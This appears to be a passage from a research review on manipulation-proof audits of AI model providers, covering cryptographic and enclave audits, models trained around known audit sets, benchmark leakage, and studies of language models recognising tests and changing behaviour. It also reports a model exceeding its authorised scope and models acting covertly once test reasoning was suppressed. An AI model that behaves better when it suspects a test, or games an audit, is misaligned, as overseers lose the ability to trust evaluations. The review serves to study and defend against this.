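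3. The auditor draws 400 of the claims at random and fetches the decisions on those claims from the table, without letting the insurer learn which ones it is fetching.
4. The auditor calculates the result from the 400 decisions.

The third step uses private information retrieval, which lets someone read one entry of a database without revealing to the database's owner which entry it was. In the simplest version, the auditor writes a list of 2,000 numbers, with a 1 at the position of the claim it wants and a 0 everywhere else. It encrypts each number separately so that the insurer can't tell the 1 from the zeros, using a scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted values. The insurer multiplies each encrypted number by the decision at that position (1 for approval, 0 for denial) and adds up the products. Every position except the chosen one contributes zero, so the total is an encrypted copy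 of the decision the auditor wanted, which only the auditor can decrypt.

R²esPIR uses a faster scheme called VeriSimplePIR, which arranges the decisions in a grid so that the auditor's encrypted list needs only one number per column. The scheme also lets the auditor check that the insurer worked from the committed table, which prevents the insurer from changing decisions during the audit.

Each retrieval from a 128 KiB table, which has room for about a million yes-or-no decisions, took about one millisecond and 8 KiB of traffic. With an 8 GiB table, a retrieval took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude preparing the digest, which the insurer does once. Running the model on encrypted claims would hide more, but it is far slower because every layer of the model requires encrypted calculations. With R²esPIR, the model runs normally, and the main extra work is running it on 2,000 claims instead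 of 400.

### How much harder the larger set makes cheating

The paper's main theorem gives a number of changed answers that is enough for an unfair provider to pass with probability at least 1 − r:

(d − ε + √(2·ln(4/r) / n_min)) · N_min

Here d is the gap on the candidate set and N_min is the size of the smaller group in that set. N_min replaces the n_min of the earlier formula because the provider has to make changes throughout the candidate set. The square root is also new. It is the amount by which the provider has to overcorrect, because the auditor's random sample may show a larger gap than the candidate set as a whole.

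Suppose the 2,000 claims and the 400 audited claims are each split equally between the groups, and the provider wants to pass with probability 0.95. The margin is then 0.21, so the provider must change 220 answers instead of two to hide an excess of 0.01. That number is sufficient but not a minimum, and a provider willing to take more risk can change fewer.

The calculation also works only if the auditor permits a gap of more than 0.21, since a provider can't reduce a gap below zero. If the permitted gap is 0.05 and the true gap is 0.06, the provider can at most remove the gap entirely, which takes 60 changes. If it approves about half of all claims, it then passes roughly 75% of the time. Without cheating, it would pass about 40% of the time, because a sample of 400 is too small to measure a gap this precisely.

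The experiments in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* use models trained on credit card records, on COMPAS (a dataset about criminal reoffending) and on social media posts labelled for hate speech. The auditor examines half of the candidate set, and the provider wants to hide half of its true gap. The paper measures each model's gap and then calculates the number of changes and the chance of detection from the formulas. Four of the seven settings, with 50 canaries and q = 0.8, came out as follows:

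| Dataset and groups | Changes in an ordinary audit | Changes under R²esPIR | Detection in an ordinary audit | Detection under R²esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The provider has to change about four times as many answers, but the chance of catching it at most doubles. In all seven settings the safety margin exceeds the permitted gap, so the provider removes its entire gap instead of half, and does so in a set twice as large. Detection depends on the share of answers that the provider changes, and only the overcorrection raises that share. A candidate set ten times as large would require ten times as many changes but would not make any single canary more likely to expose the cheating.

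Whether the extra changes deter a cheater depends on how much work they take. A program can alter 156 approvals as easily as 39. Lowering a failure rate is harder, because the insurer first has to find out which decisions are wrong. If its adjusters do this by hand, they must review all 2,000 claims instead of 400, and a candidate set of 40,000 would take them far longer.

The insurer still sees every claim in the candidate set, so those claims are no longer secret afterwards. It can also use a better model for the whole set than it uses for customers, because the digest commits it only to a table of decisions, not to the model that produced them. The paper describes R²esPIR as a proof of concept, and says that running a committed model on encrypted queries would be stronger but still takes too much computation to be practical.

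### Sealing the audit inside ordinary traffic

In deVadoss's sealed audit, the auditor scores real claims rather than test claims. It commits in advance to a secret list of queue positions and scores the claims that fall at those positions. The insurer must see every claim to do business, but it doesn't know which ones the auditor will score. If it has adjusters correct all the decisions to be safe, its customers get the corrected decisions too.

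deVadoss compares this with an audit that uses separate test claims. Let p be the true failure rate, v the probability that the model recognises a test claim, and c the proportion by which its failure rate falls when it does. The auditor then observes a failure rate of p·(1 − v·c), and the probability of false certification is the probability that a model with this lower rate would pass. The usual statistical guarantee no longer applies to the true rate. In a sealed audit, by contrast, each audited claim has the same failure probability p as the rest of the traffic, so the guarantee holds.

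The auditor draws the positions at random, so whether the 17th claim is on the list doesn't depend on its contents. The published commitment hides the list. When the model decides the 17th claim, it therefore has no information that makes that claim more or less likely to count than any other, and no basis for treating audited claims differently. The commitment is also binding, so the auditor can't replace positions once the results are in.

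Suppose the permitted failure rate is 5%, the audit covers 300 claims and α is 0.05. The auditor may then certify a model with at most 8 failures. A model that really fails on 8% of claims averages 24 failures, and its chance of being wrongly certified is about 0.0001. If it recognises every test claim and fails 60% less often on those claims, it averages 9.6 failures (3.2%), and its chance of being wrongly certified rises to 0.38.

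deVadoss's own figures are for 400 claims and the stricter α of 0.025, again with a 60% reduction on recognised claims:

| True failure rate | Sealed audit | Model recognises half of the test claims | Three-quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.002 | 0.087 | 0.330 | 0.743 |
| 8% | below 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.371 |
| 10% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.122 |

Partial recognition does little harm when the true rate is far above the limit. It matters most when the true rate is just above the limit, which is also when providers have the most to gain from a small improvement in the result.

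A regulator can use the same sample to grade the auditor. If the auditor certified the model at a failure rate of r, the regulator takes each sealed claim and squares the difference between r and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The average penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is smallest when r equals the true rate p. An auditor who reported 3.2% after a recognisable audit would receive a higher average penalty than one who reported 8%.

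The method still needs an independent adjuster who can judge the decisions afterwards and whose work the insurer cannot see until then. If the adjuster asks for the file on the 17th claim while the insurer can still amend its decision, the insurer learns which decision to correct. deVadoss has no technical answer to a provider that controls the judging, and leaves that problem to institutions.

A commitment also can't stop a corrupt auditor from privately telling the insurer which positions are on the list. A randomness beacon could solve this. The insurer would commit to the month's decisions first, and a later beacon value would pick the positions, so there would be no list to leak beforehand.

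Sealed audits require a model that is already in use, so its mistakes affect real customers while the audit runs. A few hundred random cases also provide little evidence about rare events, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. deVadoss calculated the probabilities and checked one of them by simulation, but did not test a language model or a working system. The paper proposes a trial on a real software agent, in which researchers would deliberately leak the list in some runs and measure the difference.

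### Running the model and the challenges in secure hardware

Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. It also signs a record of the software loaded into the enclave. This signed record, called an attestation, lets a remote user check what is running before sending it secrets.

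*Attestable Audits* builds an audit on this:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. Its attestation ties the key to that software.
2. The insurer encrypts its model with this key, and the auditor encrypts its claims and test program. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. It signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the claims and the test program, and publishes the statement in a public log.
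5. When customers use the model later, another enclave loads it, checks its hash against the log and attaches a signed statement to each answer.

The protocol hides the claims from the insurer and the weights from the auditor. The last step also prevents the insurer from passing the audit with one model and serving another, as long as customers check the statements.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors without a graphics chip (GPU). Memory was limited, so the researchers compressed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to four bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversations. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed model on a GPU.

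A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave was 2.2 times as expensive as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the cost ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU. An audit of 400 claims with 1,000 tokens each would cost about $23 and take two and a half days in the enclave, compared with 48 cents and half an hour on the GPU. An auditor could afford the enclave for a small model, but the prototype could not have held a large one.

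Compression lowered the model's accuracy on the general knowledge questions from 58.9% to 51.4%. An enclave can certify that the compressed model was made from the uncompressed one, but this does not show that they behave alike. If customers use the uncompressed model, the auditor should test that one.

Newer GPUs have their own secure mode, which avoids most of the slowdown. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found it feasible to run models of 7 and 30 billion parameters securely on one GPU, though with a clear delay for users. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a machine with eight newer B200 GPUs and measured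 a speed loss of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed the system was secure.

Companies have begun to try this on real models. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot in which the non-profit worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using an open-source model as a stand-in for Anthropic's own. *Double Blind Evals* describes a 2026 pilot in which researchers from Google, OpenMined and three other organisations tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Both the model and the prompts were inside a secure GPU on Google's cloud, and the evaluator could not see the weights, nor could Google see the prompts (Google DeepMind, 2026). Some of the reserved prompts came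 from Singapore's AI safety institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

These protocols depend on the companies that make the hardware. Amazon made the hardware for the prototype and also ran the cloud. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the data centre, so the evaluators had to trust that an enclave running on Google's own machine would keep Google out. Researchers have broken enclaves, for example by giving a processor false information about the layout of its memory. An attestation identifies the software version, so anyone relying on it can reject versions with known flaws.

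An auditor can also repeat the test on enclaves from several manufacturers. A relying party then needs to trust only one of the manufacturers to believe the result. But the claims and the weights are now in several places, so one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

An enclave hides the claims from the insurer's staff, but the model still has to read them, so a model that recognises a test can behave better during it. Secure hardware therefore solves the problem of leaked and altered answers. The sealed audit also prevents the model from recognising the test, but it requires waiting for real traffic.

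### Why a flexible model can pass any black-box audit

Many auditors have neither secure hardware nor access to real traffic. They have only black-box access, which lets them send queries and read the answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines how much such an auditor can learn if the provider answers truthfully during the audit but may change its model afterwards. The new model must give the same answers to the audit queries, since the auditor could ask them again, but it may answer all other queries differently.

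They measure the auditor's remaining uncertainty by taking all the models that fit the recorded answers and finding the difference between the highest and lowest fairness gap among them. A gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so this difference is at most 2. If the provider's type of model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, the difference is exactly

2 − (s₁ + s₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has queried. An auditor who queries 10% of all possible cases in each group is left with an uncertainty of 1.8 out of 2.

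The formula depends only on how many queries the auditor makes from each group, not on which ones. Because the model is so flexible, the auditor cannot use an answer about one claim to predict how the next version will decide any other claim. Choosing each query based on earlier answers therefore does no better than random sampling. The same holds for an auditor who does not know what type of model the provider uses.

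The result is compatible with the Clopper–Pearson bound, because a random sample can still establish the failure rate of the model that the auditor tested. Sampling does not ensure that the provider keeps using that model, so a certificate also needs a commitment to the model or an attestation.

Real models have limited flexibility, and Godinot and colleagues tested how much this limits manipulation. They used three datasets and 500 configurations of four common types of model, from linear models to boosted decision trees, with an audit set of 10% of the data. More flexible models left more room for manipulation, and on two of the datasets the measure came close to its maximum of 2 for the most flexible ones. On the two larger datasets, the most accurate configurations were relatively inflexible and easy to audit, so an honest provider would tend to choose a model that is hard to manipulate.

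A dishonest company can choose a model configuration that is easier to manipulate and lose little accuracy. In most of the cases Godinot and colleagues tested, switching from the most accurate configuration to the most manipulable one lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, or should require cryptographic certificates. They did not test language models, but language models have far more capacity than the models in the experiments.

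### What an auditor can gain from private knowledge

An auditor with only black-box access may still know something about the task. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study an auditor who expects an honest model to give reasonable answers and becomes suspicious if it doesn't. They assume that the provider can recognise every audit query and changes its answers to look fair.

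The auditor's knowledge of which answers are plausible is useless if the provider has it too. The auditor accepts any answers that are both fair and plausible, so a provider with this knowledge can search for answers that meet both conditions. Such answers must exist, because otherwise the auditor could fail every provider without an audit. A public dataset or a public reference model therefore gives no protection against a provider that is willing to lie.

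A private set of labelled cases works better. The auditor compares the provider's answers with its own labels and flags the provider if there are too many disagreements. The provider does not know the labels, so its best strategy is to make its answers fair while changing as few as possible. In the mathematical model of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the chance of catching the provider depends on how unfair the auditor's labels are. The chance is zero if the labels are already fair to both groups, and it rises as they become less fair, because the provider then has to depart further from them to look fair.

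Even an honest provider's model makes mistakes, so the auditor must also tolerate about as many as the best available models make. A cheating provider can hide its changes among these mistakes.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on US employment data and photographs of celebrities. They falsified the answers by applying four standard methods for making a model fairer to the audit queries only. This let a provider hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled cases. When the task was to recognise whether a person was smiling, the unfairness a provider could hide fell towards zero as the number of cases grew. Models do this task well, so the auditor could set a strict limit on disagreements. In the other three settings shown, some unfairness remained hidden however many cases the auditor had.

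## Experiments in which the audited party knew or recognised the test

A provider that knows the challenges before it trains its model can train the model to give the right answers during the audit. Every log and proof is then genuine, and the provider doesn't have to falsify answers, which an auditor with canaries or private labels may notice.

### Models trained around a known audit set

Luck and colleagues tested how much a provider can gain from this knowledge. They used six public datasets on employment, income, credit, crime rates and reoffending. They set aside 30% of the cases in each dataset to represent future customers and gave the auditor another 1,000 cases, or 500 for the smallest dataset. The provider saw the auditor's cases, arranged its training data around them and trained a decision tree in the ordinary way.

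On all six datasets, the trees did well on the audit set and badly on the cases set aside. The largest drop was the one mentioned earlier, from over 99% accuracy to under 30%. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so a score under 30% means the provider had trained the model to be wrong.

Fairness audits failed in the same way. On three of the datasets, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable decisions was close to 0 on the audit set but close to 1 on fresh cases, meaning that nearly everyone in one group got the favourable decision and almost nobody in the other did.

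In the experiment closest to the insurer's case, the provider wanted to deny as many cases as possible. Luck and colleagues used the employment data to train a model whose denial rate on the audit set stayed close to an honest model's, but which denied almost all fresh cases. It was still about 60% accurate on the fresh cases, because denial was correct for about that share of them.

The attacks on accuracy and fairness also worked when the provider knew only a small part of the audit set. The experiments varied the size of that part together with the share of ordinary training cases that were mislabelled, so they can't separate the two effects. But a calculation shows why partial knowledge helps a model reach a pass mark. DeVadoss's rule allows at most 11 failures in 400 claims. A model that decides every known claim correctly and fails on 8% of the others would pass less than once in a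 thousand audits if the insurer knew none of the claims, 12% of the time if it knew half, and 90% of the time if it knew three-quarters.

Luck and colleagues ran two standard statistical tests on each feature separately, one comparing averages and the other comparing the spread of values, and neither exposed the forged training data. On these measures, the forged data resembled the audit set more closely than honest data did. They also proved that a broad family of similar comparisons can fail, though they leave open whether some other test would work.

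The main experiments used decision trees, which can memorise their training cases exactly. A variant of the attack also worked on boosted ensembles of 500 trees, on three datasets. The results for neural networks were weaker. On the employment data, a network averaged 89% accuracy on the audit set and 70% on fresh cases over ten runs. The gap is large, but a model with 89% accuracy would fail an audit with a pass mark of 95%. Luck and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and they did not test language models. Their experiments show that a genuine certificate can be worthless if the provider knew the challenges, but not how many providers would carry out such an attack.

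Luck and colleagues found that six of nine certification schemes are at least partly exposed to forged data. Three are exposed as designed. One relies on the provider to commit to honest training data, another lets the provider supply the audit data, and the third certifies private training without checking for duplicate records. The other three are exposed if the auditor uses a public dataset, which their designers mention as an option. Commit-sample-prove would repair these three.

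The remaining three schemes resist the attack. In one, by Kang and colleagues (2022), the provider already commits first. The other two use real customers' cases, so they can check the model only once it is in use. All nine schemes are research proposals, and the review does not cover the audits that companies buy today.

### Leaked questions and reworded ones

A provider can accidentally train a language model on the challenges, because the training data may include web pages that contain them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of 20 benchmarks, found that some base models (models before any further training for use as assistants) reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell how much of its score comes from the leak. Researchers can measure this effect by leaking questions on purpose.

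In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models from four families on the published wording of a hundred school mathematics problems. They compared each model's results on those problems with its results on similar problems they had held back. This training raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on the published wording and by 19 points on versions that kept the same facts, numbers and answers but used wording the models had never seen. About 76% of the gain carried over to the reworded versions (95% interval: 50% to 113%).

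This result weakens a common check, in which an auditor compares a model's score on the published questions with its score on reworded ones. In this experiment the check would have found a difference of only 6 points and missed the other 19. An auditor also can't renew an old challenge set by rewording it. If the insurer has trained its model on a claim for a burst pipe, most of the advantage carries over to a reworded claim with the same pipe, damage and policy.

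Opoku and Banahene also ran the rewording check on five open models, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 science questions. They found no sign that any model did better on the published wording from having seen it before. This is weak evidence that the models had not seen the published questions, because the data could not rule out an advantage of up to 21 points for some models. The paper's rule for declaring a leak would also detect a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits.

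Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed a larger set of deliberate leaks. Other researchers had trained 74 versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023, under known conditions. Xiao and Cheng measured how much better each version did on the original wording of four benchmarks than on a reworded one, and subtracted the same difference for a clean model:

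| What the model had trained on | Extra accuracy on the original wording |
|---|---|
| Legitimate training questions only | −1.2 points |
| Test questions, one pass | +6.2 points |
| Test questions, standard training | +18.7 points |
| Test questions, faster learning rate | +22.6 points |
| Reworded test questions | −9.1 points |

In the last row, models that had trained on reworded questions were wrongly classified as uncontaminated because they did better on the rewording. Xiao and Cheng found a 33-point advantage on the reworded questions when they compared them with newly written ones. Newly written questions are therefore the safer comparison, although they take more work to produce and may differ in difficulty.

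Xiao and Cheng then asked whether leaks distort rankings. Rewording the questions barely changed the ranking of 47 public models (a correlation of 0.997 with the original ranking), and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972. They conclude that leaks raise most models' scores by similar amounts. This may no longer hold, because their models date mostly from 2023 and 2024. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that some recent models changed places once they got no credit for leaked questions. Even a leak that helps every model equally can raise them all above a certificate's fixed threshold.

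These experiments show what a leak can do, but the effect depends on how concentrated the leaked questions are in the training data. Training directly on a hundred test questions is far more concentrated than including each of them once in a huge body of web text. In another experiment by Opoku and Banahene, the leaked problems made up a small part of the training data for two small models. The advantage of the published wording was only 2 points in one model and 4 in the other, and the 4-point advantage could have been due to chance. A provider that wants to pass can train on a higher concentration of leaked questions.

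*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes an examination system for AI that would limit such leaks. Examiners publish hashes of the questions and answers in advance, keep the questions secret until the model runs, and replace a fixed share of the questions every round. Given the rewording results, the replacements have to be new questions rather than reworded old ones.

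### Whether models recognise a test

A model may recognise a challenge by its form even if the challenge is fresh and secret. The auditor's test claims might all have the same length, lack spelling mistakes or contain a suspiciously neat dilemma. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) states the assumption this threatens, that a model follows nearly the same policy under test as in use. If the two policies differ, good behaviour in the audit is ambiguous evidence of how the model will behave with customers.

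Researchers usually measure recognition as Li and colleagues did, by asking models whether a transcript comes from a test. That study used 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and reported AUROC scores of 0.76 to 0.89. These scores depend on the method, and a set of questions that worked well for one model could understate another's score by up to 0.08. The choice of transcripts also mattered, since every model tested judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in the verdicts.

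Smaller open models are worse at the task. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them, with up to 32 billion parameters. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

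Much of this ability was sensitivity to format. Nayan and colleagues used a second set of prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and two models that had seemed good at the task dropped to about chance. For models like these, an auditor can make recognition harder by giving challenges the same form as ordinary requests.

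A direct question can suggest the idea of a test to a model that might not have thought of it. Other researchers instead count how often the model's written reasoning mentions being tested. The developer of a model called Beam compares this rate in its safety tests with the rate in ordinary traffic, and treats a higher rate in the tests as a sign that they look artificial (*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)). The report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* supports this caution with its finding that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models studied.

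An auditor can't solve the problem by telling the model that it is in real use. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told this still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested.

A model can sometimes recognise a test from the task itself. The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tests for harmful behaviour that would occur only in high-stakes work, which companies probably don't yet give to AI models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a well-informed model could therefore suspect a test however realistic the files and tools are. The insurer's auditor has an easier job, because it can take its challenges from an archive of ordinary claims.

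Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a similar approach at OpenAI. They took real conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Suspicion of a test appeared in the models' output about as often in these replays as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional safety tests.

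The replays also predicted behaviour after release better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. Among the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose frequency changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 92% of cases and the difficult prompts in 54%. But one form of cheating with a calculator tool was 21 times as common after release as the replays had suggested, mainly because the test environment did not reproduce the real one closely enough.

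A replay, like a sealed audit, draws its challenges from real use. Mistakes made in a replay never reach a customer, but its cases are old and its environment is only a copy. An outside auditor would also need the provider's conversations, although Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats gave weaker but still useful predictions.

### How much recognition changes behaviour

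A model's recognition of a test matters to an auditor only if the model then acts differently. *SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark of hazardous tasks for AI models that control robots. The models mentioned a possible test in their reasoning in 19% of episodes with a single exchange and in 6% of those in which the model acted and saw the results. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Two other open models also behaved unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

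This is a correlation, and the suspicion may not have caused the caution, since an obviously dangerous task could prompt both. The models also didn't always become more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test, decided that it was supposed to pour a liquid, and poured it.

If suspicion did cause the whole difference, its effect on an audit would depend on how often the model became suspicious. DeepSeek's unsafe rate was 38% lower when it suspected a test. If a claims model with a true failure rate of 6% improved by the same proportion, and the auditor again allowed 11 failures in 400 claims, the model would pass 0.2% of the time when it recognised none of the claims as tests, 0.6% when it recognised 19% of them, and 20% when it recognised them all. Keeping the claims secret beforehand would not change these figures, because the model only needs to recognise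 that a claim is a test.

Researchers can learn more about the cause by changing what the model believes. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Both messages made the models more cautious, so the models may have reacted to any hint that the answer mattered.

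Individual results also differed widely from the average. Of 140 combinations of model and introduction, only 21 showed a statistically significant change, but calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. In a separate experiment with one model and 2,587 pairs of prompts, outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the task was hypothetical. Compliance barely changed, and an increase in ambiguous answers accounted for most of the difference.

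A third method is to suppress the model's internal signs that it recognises a test and observe its behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, often noticed that it was being tested. When researchers tried to suppress this awareness, the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Anthropic concluded that the awareness explained only part of the improvement over those models. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which models took more covert actions after researchers removed the reasoning about tests.

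Other studies have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found a difference in compliance of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that voiced awareness of a test had limited influence on behaviour. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link such awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. The effect seems to vary with the model and the behaviour, so an auditor can't correct for it with a standard factor from the literature.

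The error can also be in either direction. A model may behave worse than usual if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it expects no real harm, and better if it realises the test is about its good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident during a UK government test, measured the two beliefs separately for this reason. Most of the models it studied, in a majority of their runs, considered whether the internet services they reached were simulated.

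This makes a perfect result hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether models stay within their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none. Astra may have learned to respect limits in general or only in tests like this one. A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

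The results of these experiments could all occur with an honest provider. A model can learn to behave differently in tests from training that rewards good behaviour in situations resembling them, and the provider may be as mistaken about the result as the auditor. The experiments also can't show how a particular provider's model will behave in use. To find that out, the auditor needs to compare test results with real traffic, through either a sealed audit or a replay.

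### Graders who know whose answer they are marking

A person or model also has to decide whether each answer was a failure, and may be swayed by knowing who gave it. Auditors increasingly use AI models for this because people are too slow to grade thousands of answers. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) ran a pilot to test whether such graders are impartial.

Three models answered 58 questions, half of them factual and half about politics or preferences. Seven AI judges scored each stored answer twice, once without the author's name and once with it. No judge scored its own answers. Because the answer was the same both times, any systematic change in its score had to come from the name.

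On most factual questions, the name made little difference. The largest changes came on politically sensitive questions about the rivalry over computer chips, where two judges, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 32B, changed their scores for one author by an average of 7.0 and 5.2 points respectively, which Pardasani and Singh describe as increases. Another judge, Mistral Large 3, gave the same author lower scores on political topics once it knew the name, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

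The evidence is thin. For the two main categories of question, the paper reports 36 combinations of judge, author and category. Three have a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. The smallest p-value given for any subset of the questions is 0.0033, but the simplest correction for 36 comparisons would require a value below 0.0014. The text also treats a positive difference as a higher score for the named answer, but the formula subtracts the named score from the anonymous one, which would make that difference negative.

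Even so, the pilot supports the easy precaution of not telling the adjuster who reviews the insurer's decisions which company's model made them, or whether a model made them at all. The adjuster doesn't need to know, and a grader with a commercial or national loyalty could change the outcome of a close audit by reversing two or three verdicts.

Pardasani and Singh propose making the blinding checkable by having the judge commit to its score for the anonymous answer before it receives the author's name. But the commitment proves only that the score came before the name was officially announced, and someone could have given the judge the name earlier.

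Writing may still carry traces of its author after the name is removed. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, models judged unlabelled transcripts differently depending on which model had written them, and most of that difference came from style rather than the users' tasks. Short answers in a fixed form, such as "approve" or "deny" with the relevant policy clause, give a grader less to recognise than free text.

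## Field cases and simulations of audits with known questions or known dates

Evidence of what companies do when they know an audit's questions is scarce because it usually comes from leaks. The best-documented case involves advertising, not a test of an AI model. In 2024, Japanese regulators were concerned about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which ranged from fraudulent investment schemes to fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. In December 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters used internal documents to describe how Meta, which owns both platforms, responded. His article was part of a body of work that later won a Pulitzer Prize.

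### Searches that the company could see

Meta runs a public database, the Ad Library, where anyone can search the ads on its platforms by keyword. Its staff realised that regulators were using these searches as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scams. Meta feared that if it failed, Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

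The staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most to find scams in the library. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted any ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and none in the last four days of the campaign. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not require verification. The ministry declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the cleaner searches influenced that decision.

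Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading. He said the company had removed the ads from its systems altogether, and that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform. He added that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Meta did delete scam ads, but it targeted the ones that regulators were likely to find. If 10,000 scam ads were running in Japan and the regulators' searches found 1,000 of them, deleting those 1,000 would reduce the regulators' count by 100% and the true number by 10%. The actual proportions are unknown, and they can't be inferred from a fall in user reports that followed many different measures. Staff wrote that they wanted problematic ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and later compiled keyword lists for other countries to mimic what regulators there might search for. This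 is strong evidence that Meta was optimizing for the regulators' searches, although it's unknown how far the result misled them.

Verification, which applies to all advertisers, had a less dramatic effect. In Meta's own tests, it immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in places that required it, such as Taiwan. Some of the harm moved to other countries, where Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often, so an audit limited to Taiwan would have missed it.

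*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* treats the case as an audit in which the provider can observe the queries. A secret list of keywords would protect only the first search, since Meta operates the library and can see what people search for. The regulator could instead require Meta to commit to a list of all the ads it had shown in Japan in the past week, including any it had since deleted. The regulator would then use a randomness beacon to pick which ads to inspect, but would still need a way to check that the list was complete.

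### A tested model that differed from the released one

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public website that ranks language models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores, and a model that scores 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them. Visitors write new prompts every day, so a provider can't train on the exact questions beforehand, but it can choose which model to enter.

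In April 2025 Meta released Maverick, a model in its Llama 4 family, after entering a different version in the Arena. Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised its entry to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When Arena tested the released version, it ranked around 32nd, according to a user quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

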